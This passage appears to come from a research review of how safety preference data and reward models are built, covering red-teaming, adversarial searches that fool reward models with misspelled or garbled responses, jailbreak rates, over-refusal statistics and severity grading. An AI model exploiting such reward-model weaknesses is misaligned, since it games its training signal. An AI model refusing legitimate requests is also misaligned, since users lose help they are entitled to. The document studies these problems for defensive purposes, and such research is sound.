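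Human testing offers some independent support. More than 350 people took part in Meta's red-teaming, and the company used what they found to train later versions. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of prompts that drew out a violating response fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour over several rounds. At these rates, collecting 1,000 violating responses would take about 560 person-hours at the start and 2,200 by the end.

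In a separate evaluation on roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, human raters found fewer violations in the Llama 2 chat models than in most other models tested. The Llama 2 models did worst on unqualified advice, such as medical or financial advice, partly because some responses lacked a disclaimer. This category is the closest to the mould question.

### Searching for a reward model's mistakes

Automated search directly targets the responses that a reward model gets wrong. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) propose REFORM, which looks for bad responses with high scores and good responses with low ones.

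To find overrated bad responses, the method first trains a language model on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step, the method takes the five most likely next tokens and picks the one that gives the text so far the highest score, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent. To find underrated good responses, it uses a normally trained language model and favors low-scoring tokens.

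REFORM starts from the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model has the lowest loss, and generates new variants of their responses. It keeps a bad variant only if the reward model scores it above the original chosen response, and a good variant only if the reward model scores it below the original rejected response. It then pairs each variant it keeps with that original response, labels the pair correctly, and trains a new reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs.

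Pathmanathan and Huang start from the lowest-loss pairs, citing earlier evidence that such pairs strongly shape what a reward model learns. A pair with a wide margin barely influences the scores any more, but the variants make it informative again. If a variant reverses the order by 3 points, for example, the new pair has a loss of about 3.

The researchers tested REFORM on Bai and colleagues' data and on BeaverTails. On average, the new reward models lost less accuracy when the researchers padded the test responses or repeated or misspelled the harmful words in them. The method did slightly worse when they put those words in capitals. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on the first dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the second. Each test used 512 pairs, so these drops amount to three and about nine pairs and could easily be chance.

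The new pairs had to be mixed with the old ones. When Pathmanathan and Huang continued training the existing BeaverTails reward model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. An AI judge rated language models trained with the successfully retrained reward models about as harmless as before or slightly more so.

REFORM outperformed simpler methods mainly at finding good responses with low scores. Giving a bad response a high score is the more dangerous mistake, and simpler methods, such as randomly changing the text, found those cases about as well. The researchers also warn that REFORM can't find every failure.

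In one REFORM example, someone asked how to obtain and share another person's data illegally. Both original responses gave help, and the reward model scored them 3.4 and 2.8. REFORM found a misspelled answer that scored 6.0. Adding it as the rejected response corrects the reward model's preference for the misspelled text, but the chosen response is still harmful, so the pair teaches the reward model something about spelling and very little about danger.

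Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate language model, the adversary, to find overrated responses. For a target reward model with score r₁ and a second reward model with score r₂, the adversary receives

r₁ − λ × r₂

when r₁ is above the average score of ordinary responses to the prompt. The number λ is usually greater than 1, so the adversary gains most from responses that the target likes and the second reward model strongly dislikes. When r₁ is below the average, the adversary receives a lower reward, which pushes it to raise r₁ first.

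The adversary fooled three leading reward models more than 80% of the time. Some of the responses it found had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. In a controlled test, where a larger reward model stood in for true quality, the adversary always found a response that scored above average but was among the worst 5% in quality. Responses from a language model trained far past its best point met both conditions only 1.3% of the time, so deliberate search can find failures that ordinary over-optimisation rarely produces.

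Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as rejected examples, each paired with an above-average ordinary response. They retrained the reward model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Reinforcement learning with the improved reward model could run for three times as many steps before the language model began to exploit the reward model's errors.

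This is good evidence about the upper tail of reward scores, where bad responses do the most damage during training. But the bad responses here were mostly gibberish, and the method depends on a second reward model to detect the problem. If both reward models overrated the bleach-and-ammonia recipe, perhaps because both were trained on similar top-heavy data, the adversary would not be rewarded for writing it.

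Disagreement between reward models is also a poor indicator of quality among ordinary responses. Its correlation with true quality was only −0.05 for these, compared with −0.70 for the adversary's responses. Large disagreements can help a developer find strange and terrible responses, but they are little help in finding mildly bad ones.

### Where the bad responses come from

The source of the bad responses can matter more than their number. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built safety preference pairs in several ways from the same 10,000 prompts and used each set to train six language models with DPO. The safest models were trained on pairs of the best and worst of their own responses, as ranked by a reward model. The least safe were trained on pairs that combined a response from a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, with one of their own. Pairs drawn from several models'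 responses gave results in between. The choice of method made hardly any difference to scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests.

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to shallow cues. A simple classifier could easily tell GPT-4o's responses from the smaller model's, and the training loss on these pairs dropped almost to zero within a few steps. The models had probably learned to recognise a writing style instead of what makes a response safe. Wrong labels may also have contributed, since nobody checked that GPT-4o's response was the safer one in each pair. But wrong labels can't fully explain the result, because pools ranked by a reward model also did worse than the model's own responses. The test used only 100 harmful prompts and counted only responses with the highest harm rating, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

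A developer who pairs crude red-team responses with polished answers from experts could run into the same problem. The reward model might reward polish and overrate a dangerous answer that is well written. The Nemotron-Cascade recipe, which pairs good responses from a weaker model with bad ones from a stronger model, makes polish a less useful cue.

Training on newly sampled responses also seems to help. In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared training on the fixed pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF with training on pairs sampled repeatedly from the current language model and ranked by a reward model. The table gives the average share of unsafe responses across three safety benchmarks.

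| Language model | Fixed pairs | Fresh pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 25.7% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.8% | 4.8% |

The fresh pairs took about 340 times as much computation. They changed both the good and the bad responses, so the experiment can't show which change mattered more.

Kumar and colleagues changed only the order of the pairs. They started with language models whose safety guardrails had been removed, and compared each model's response to a prompt with the safe and unsafe responses in the pair. A pair counted as easy if the model's response was closer in meaning to the safe one. Training began with the easy pairs and gradually added harder ones. Compared with standard training on the same data, this order reduced harmful responses on three unfamiliar benchmarks by 13.6 percentage points and successful jailbreaks by 16.5 points. It also matched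 the safety of standard training with 25% less data. However, GPT-4o-mini both selected the training pairs and judged the results, so it could have missed the same kinds of harm in both steps.

Most of these tests used new prompts but familiar kinds of harm, usually openly harmful requests. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) tests whether models that take images can recognise hidden consequences, which is closer to the mould question. Training with 9,247 safety pairs from one dataset raised the risk-recognition score of an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 0.09 to 0.30. Training with 17,328 pairs from another dataset raised it only to 0.19. In more advanced models, the same kind of training could weaken reasoning and produce simpler, templated answers. *OOD-MMSafe* attributes this to fixed training examples whose reasoning was worse than the models' own.

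Collecting more bad responses therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model will judge unfamiliar dangers better. None of these experiments varied the severity of the bad responses while keeping their number and source the same, so they don't show whether 1,000 extremely harmful responses are more useful than 1,000 mildly harmful ones.

### The cost in false refusals

The most obvious drawback of training on bad responses is false refusal, where a model declines a legitimate request because it looks unsafe. In the Llama 2 experiment, false refusals became more common as Meta added safety data. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts, or one in 2,000. The rate was much higher on 210 prompts that Meta had designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Words like "bomb" were enough to trigger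 false refusals.

Chehbouni and colleagues found a much larger drawback in older, smaller models. They trained three language models on either the helpfulness data alone or the full public release of Bai and colleagues' data, then tested them on XSTest, a benchmark that includes unsafe requests and safe ones that sound alarming.

| Language model | Training data | Refused safe requests | Refused unsafe requests |
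|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | Full release | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full release | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full release | 26.0% | 62.5% |

Training on the red-team data clearly changed the models' behaviour, but not all of their refusals reflect an understanding of harm. The researchers detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear in replies like "I'm so sorry I don't understand". The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full release, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data alone. Since nearly half of the chosen responses in the red-team data were simply unhelpful, the models may have learned to give confused replies as well as cautious ones. They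 also refused safe questions about some identity groups far more often than safe questions about others.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of request is. Suppose 1% of requests are safe but sound alarming, and 0.1% are unsafe. At the rates for OPT 2.7B, the model would wrongly refuse about 260 of every 100,000 requests and correctly refuse about 62. A wrong refusal usually harms the user much less than a dangerous answer, so the trade could still be worthwhile where the potential harm is severe, but not where the "unsafe" requests are mostly attempts to get the model to swear.

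Much of this loss of helpfulness may be avoidable. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 papers that cite Bai and colleagues' work and found that half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often describing it as inevitable. They argue that many refusals of safe requests come instead from crude goals and poor data. Kumar and colleagues report almost no false refusals on XSTest after training on their filtered pairs, which supports this view. But they used newer and larger language models, so the result can't be attributed to the cleaner data alone.

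Reward models can learn shallow cues for safe answers as well as for unsafe requests. *Preference learning in shades of gray* examines which words influenced a classifier that predicts preferences. When a person said they felt better after getting drunk, words such as "calm", "mindfulness" and "breaths" in the reply counted strongly in its favour. These words suit a caring answer, but a reward model that relies on them might also give a high score to dangerous advice in a soothing tone.

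### The people who read the bad responses

Red-teaming can also distress the people who have to read what the models produce. Bai and colleagues warned workers that they might see upsetting content and frequently invited them to stop and switch to the helpfulness task. These precautions suggest the researchers expected the work to be unpleasant, but don't show how it affected the workers.

A few people may have done most of this reading. When Bai and colleagues selected their regular workers on one of their platforms, about 20 people had produced around 80% of the data. If the 42,000 red-teaming comparisons in the base stage followed the same pattern, each of these people would have made about 1,700 of them on average, choosing the more harmful reply each time.

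Automated search could spare people much of this. Bukharin and colleagues' method adds its rejected examples to the training data without further human labelling. This works when the bad responses are full of random text and almost any ordinary response is better. But a developer would still need someone who knows enough chemistry to recognise dangerous cleaning advice in a fluent answer.

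## Can labels record how bad a response is?

Developers can also ask annotators different questions about the responses they already have. If annotators only choose the better of two responses, the label is the same whether the other one is boring or dangerous. Annotators could instead identify the worst response in a list, reject every response, or rate the harm directly.

### Naming the worst as well as the best

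In best-worst scaling, an annotator sees a short list, usually of four items, and picks the best and the worst. Four items form six pairs, and these two choices determine the order within five of them. If someone picks the excellent answer to the mould question as best and the bleach-and-ammonia recipe as worst, only the order of the good and mediocre answers remains unknown. The five known comparisons include all three that involve the recipe, so a full ranking would add nothing about its place in the list. Pairing only the best answer with the worst would keep just one of the five.

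Treating the five comparisons as separate preference pairs breaks the rule that Khetan and Oh explain for splitting up rankings, because the comparisons pair each middle response with the worst one but not with the other middle one. It is safer to instead add the Plackett-Luce probabilities of the two full rankings that fit the label. In the mould example these are 46% and 17%, so annotators would give this label about 63% of the time.

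The strongest evidence for best-worst scaling comes from a different task, judging how positive or negative words are. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared it with ratings on 3,207 English words and short phrases, using more than 64,000 annotations per method. Crowdworkers either rated single terms from −4 to 4 or picked the most positive and most negative of four terms. The researchers randomly split each method's annotations in half, ranked the terms using each half, and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling needed about 30% as many annotations as ratings to reach 0.95.

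The gap was much wider for phrases that are hard to judge. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17. Judging whether a chatbot's advice is dangerous is at least as hard, so the method looks promising. But the test measured whether annotators would produce the same ranking again, not whether the ranking was right. Each best-worst annotation also requires reading four items, which takes longer for long answers than for single words.

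Kiritchenko and Mohammad scored each term by how often annotators picked it as most positive, minus how often they picked it as most negative. If responses were scored this way, a harmful response and a far worse one would both score −1 if each appeared only in lists with harmless responses. If 1% of responses were harmful and each response appeared in eight random lists of four, about 79% of the harmful ones would never share a list with another harmful response.

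### Letting annotators reject everything

Best-worst scaling can't show whether the best response in a list is acceptable. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* proposes adding an outside option, a label that lets the annotator reject every response shown. Let R(i) be the quality of response i minus the minimum that annotators will accept for that prompt. Rejecting everything then has a score of 0, and with k responses the choice probabilities are

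P(choose i) = e^R(i) / (1 + e^R(1) + … + e^R(k))

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + e^R(1) + … + e^R(k))

R(i) is therefore the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks response i over rejecting them all. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, it has a meaningful zero: responses above it are acceptable, and responses below it aren't. Take two pairs, each with a margin of 3:

| Scores | Annotator picks the better | Annotator picks the worse | Annotator rejects both |
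|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −1 | 84.4% | 4.2% | 11.4% |
| −1 and −4 | 26.5% | 1.3% | 72.1% |

A Bradley-Terry model gives the better response a 95% chance of being preferred in both pairs. With the outside option, the labels also show that only the first pair contains an acceptable response.

When an annotator rejects both responses, the label doesn't show which one was worse. For the second pair, 72% of the labels would lack this information, unless the developer also asked annotators to rank what they rejected. Rejection rates also saturate for very bad responses. If each response were shown alone, annotators would accept one at −4 about 1.8% of the time and one at −8 about 0.03% of the time, so telling them apart would take a great many labels.

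Developers must also keep the rejections in the data. If they dropped half the rejections to balance the dataset, every fitted score would rise by log 2, or about 0.69, and some unacceptable responses would then score above zero. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an older Nvidia dataset, could mark a pair as having no valid response, but its builders used that mark only to delete pairs.

The experiment behind the proposal used simulated annotators instead of people. A very small language model continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier's scores stood in for true quality, with positive text counting as acceptable. The researchers added random noise to these scores to generate choices between two responses and the outside option, then trained a reward model on 10,000 such choices. In best-of-n selection, raising n from 1 to 32 improved average quality. But false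 acceptances, where the selected response was unacceptable and the reward model still scored it above zero, rose from 104 to 210.

To reduce them, the proposed method samples responses in batches and stops when one of them scores above a threshold τ, which rises with the number of responses n drawn so far:

F(τ)^n = F(0)

F(t) is the share of scores at or below t on hard prompts, where the language model rarely writes anything acceptable. With this threshold, the best of n responses to such a prompt is no more likely to pass than a single response is to score above zero. With two batches of 16, false acceptances fell from 210 to 63, but the share of acceptable responses that passed also fell, from 95.4% to 65.7%.

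The stricter threshold produced this improvement, since two batches with a threshold of zero gave 225 false acceptances. The experiment didn't include a reward model trained on ordinary pairs, so it can't show how much the outside option helped. Positive film reviews are also very different from safe household advice, so the results may not carry over.

### Harm labels and severity grades

Annotators can also judge the harm in each response separately. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers check every response against 14 kinds of harm and mark it safe only if it posed no risk of any kind. The workers then compared the responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed on 69.0% of the helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of the harmlessness comparisons. When a single question covered both, agreement was 61.7%.

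The researchers trained a reward model on helpfulness and, as in *BeaverTails*, a separate cost model on harm. If response 1 is the more harmful of a pair, the cost model's loss is

−log σ(C(1) − C(2)) − log σ(s(1) × C(1)) − log σ(s(2) × C(2))

where C is the cost and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two treat each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary response on the border between safe and harmful, whose cost is 0. This fixes a zero point, as the outside option does, but annotators still compare the two responses when both are harmful.

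The comparisons seem to be worth keeping, because harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier. With the full method, the share of a language model's responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5% over three rounds of training. New red-team prompts also contributed to that drop, so the labels don't explain all of it. The cost model's accuracy at separating safe from harmful responses fell from 95.6% in the first round to 84.5% in the second, perhaps because the remaining cases were harder.

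The method can still allow rare, severe harm because it limits the average cost. A response with a cost of 10 that appears once in 10,000 samples adds only 0.001 to that average. Dai and colleagues started with a limit on the cost of every response but replaced it because reinforcement learning couldn't easily enforce it.

A label of safe or harmful also treats all harm alike. *PKU-SafeRLHF* adds three grades of severity for 265,000 pairs of a question and an answer:

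| Grade | Typical effect | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort, no law broken | Simple personal measures |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, possibly death | Government or professional help |
| Severe | Large-scale harm to groups | National or international resources |

In principle, grades can reduce saturation. Suppose the border between two grades lies at a score of −4.5, and annotators are as noisy when grading as when comparing. They would put a response at −3 on the milder side 82% of the time, and one at −6 18% of the time. Comparisons with the mediocre response separate the two much less clearly. Grading against the border gives the same information as comparing with a bad response scoring about −4.5, so the developer doesn't have to find one.

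However, grades can't distinguish a bad response from a worse one when both get the same grade. The published examples of moderate harm include a business facing a lawsuit for using unlicensed software. The bleach-and-ammonia recipe, which could kill the person who follows it, would probably get the same grade. The annotation guidelines partly account for this by asking annotators to say which of two responses is safer even when both have the same grade.

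GPT-4 suggested labels with explanations, and human annotators then revised them. GPT-4 and crowdworkers agreed in 82.3% of cases, and the project manager and researchers in 88.2%. The first figure may flatter both sides if the crowdworkers had already seen GPT-4's suggestions. A classifier trained on the finished labels had more trouble with the most serious cases than its overall accuracy of 85% suggests:

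| Grade | Share of cases found | Share of its labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 47% | 52% |
| Moderate | 85% | 77% |
| Severe | 64% | 71% |

The classifier recognised 94% of unsafe answers as unsafe, so it probably graded most of the severe answers it got wrong as moderate. These errors matter little for a filter that blocks all harmful answers, but quite a lot for a reward model that has to give the worst answers the lowest scores.

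The cost model gave more encouraging results. Its scores tracked human safety grades, and its zero point was close to the line annotators drew between safe and unsafe responses. A model trained on both comparisons and absolute labels can therefore produce a usable scale, at least for the kinds of response it was trained on.

### Predicting a range of scores

Sometimes only a few annotators notice that a response is dangerous. Suppose annotators compare a cleaning recipe that mixes bleach and ammonia with vague advice to scrub. Nine in ten don't know that the mixture gives off toxic gas, and they find the recipe slightly better. The tenth knows and strongly prefers the vague advice. The recipe wins 90% of the comparisons, and it would win 90% however strongly the tenth annotator objected, because each label records only which response the annotator preferred.

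Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, even with unlimited data, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of responses' average scores when the data omits something that affects people's judgements, such as what they know or which instructions they received. An ordinary reward model trained on comparisons between random pairs instead ranks responses by how often they beat the others, so a strong objection from a minority counts no more than a mild one.

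Their alternative, distributional preference learning, predicts a distribution of scores for each response. One version gives every response a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over a set of evenly spaced scores. A cautious developer can then rank responses by a low quantile, such as the score that a response has only a 1% chance of falling below. With a normal distribution, this is about μ − 2.33s. A response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets 0.84, while one with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 gets −1.65, so the less controversial response wins despite its lower mean.

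The researchers tested this on the public release of Bai and colleagues' data, without giving the reward models information about which comparisons were about helpfulness and which were about harmlessness. They paired a safe response with a harmful one for each jailbreak prompt. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher.

| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
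|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Spaced scores, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Spaced scores, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking by the low quantile reduced the jailbreak rate by nearly half compared with the ordinary model trained on both kinds of data, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by 2 percentage points. Both versions that predict a distribution did worse than the ordinary model when ranked by the mean, so predicting a distribution didn't help by itself. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with these scores, so the jailbreak rate describes the reward model's preferences, not how often a chatbot would be jailbroken.

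The method detects disagreement in the labels, not a lack of data. Jailbroken answers are both helpful and harmful, so their helpfulness and harmfulness labels conflict and the predicted range widens. But if no annotator saw the toxic recipe, or none knew the chemistry, the labels would not conflict and the low quantile might look fine.

### How stable are harm ratings?

Grades are useful only if people apply them consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts each contained the same request in different words. When the same person rated both prompts in a pair, the ratings were within 15 points in 70.8% of cases but more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a nearly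 identical request.

People may be better at ordering prompts by harm than at grading them. In four other pairs, where the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other, only 7.9% of annotators' ratings reversed that order by more than 15 points. The prompts and cut-offs were different, so this result isn't directly comparable, but it fits the idea that comparisons are more consistent than grades. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also found that when the same worker rated a word or phrase twice, the rating changed 37% of the time, and those changes averaged 1.27 points on the nine-point scale.

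More annotators would average out these random changes, but not a shared bias. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated harm about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in ratings could be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

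Three pairs of prompts are weak evidence about harm ratings in general. The annotators were also rating requests, and they might rate a concrete response more consistently. Comparisons are noisy too, as the disagreements between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers showed. A developer could measure this inconsistency by showing annotators a few repeated or reworded items, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest.

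### Written rules and graders

A developer can also write down what counts as harmful and have a language model grade responses against that description. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (OpenAI, 2024) describes an early system that combined rule-based scores with a reward model trained for helpfulness. Using the rules alone on safety prompts slightly increased false refusals, so the reward model was helping to limit them. Larger graders also reduced false refusals, while safety stayed about the same.

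For GPT-5, OpenAI made severity part of the reward. As *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* explains, each response to a safety-related prompt gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. The safety score measures how well the response follows a written policy for that type of request. It is 1 for full compliance, 0 for severe or definite violations, and in between for borderline, minor ones. A response can also earn a high helpfulness score by declining and offering useful alternatives. With some invented scores:

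| Response to a dangerous request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague but slightly risky advice | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores makes some gaps in comparison data much less important. If the helpfulness model badly overrates a dangerous response, a safety score of 0 still makes the reward 0. A fixed penalty wouldn't guarantee this, because a large enough overestimate could outweigh it. But instructions for a burglary and for a mass poisoning could both get a safety score of 0. If every sampled response to a prompt scores 0, the reward doesn't train the model to prefer the milder ones.

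OpenAI compared this approach with refusal training in two otherwise similar models. Human reviewers, who didn't see the company's policy, rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They rated a third fewer of the new model's responses clearly unsafe, and found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The new method also changed the example answers used before reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the graded reward alone. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of the older o3's, but these models differ in many other ways.

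The method section doesn't specify whether human comparisons helped to train either score. Citing Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same paper describes a different approach at that company. Anthropic preferred responses that followed its policy and were more helpful, which brings written rules into the comparisons. These accounts are too brief to show how much either company still depends on ordinary comparisons for safety.

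Newer work gives graders more detailed instructions. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the grader sees a description of each level, some correctly graded examples, and the conversation so far, and must give its evidence before choosing a level. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that written scoring guidelines brought a grader's scores significantly closer to human ones. Closer agreement with people is useful, but it also means the grader misses problems that people miss.

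Rules can also miss a danger because of the kind of request they are written for. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* uses a five-point scale as a training reward for both a model's answer and its private reasoning. Under the scale's instructions, the grader treats the user's request as harmful and scores how fully the response carries it out. The mould question is innocent, so the scale has no sensible grade for an answer that recommends bleach and ammonia. OpenAI's product of scores has a similar gap, since it applies only to prompts already identified as safety-related. If nobody flags the mould question, the recipe's reward comes from whatever scores ordinary answers, which may be a reward model trained on comparisons that never included that recipe.
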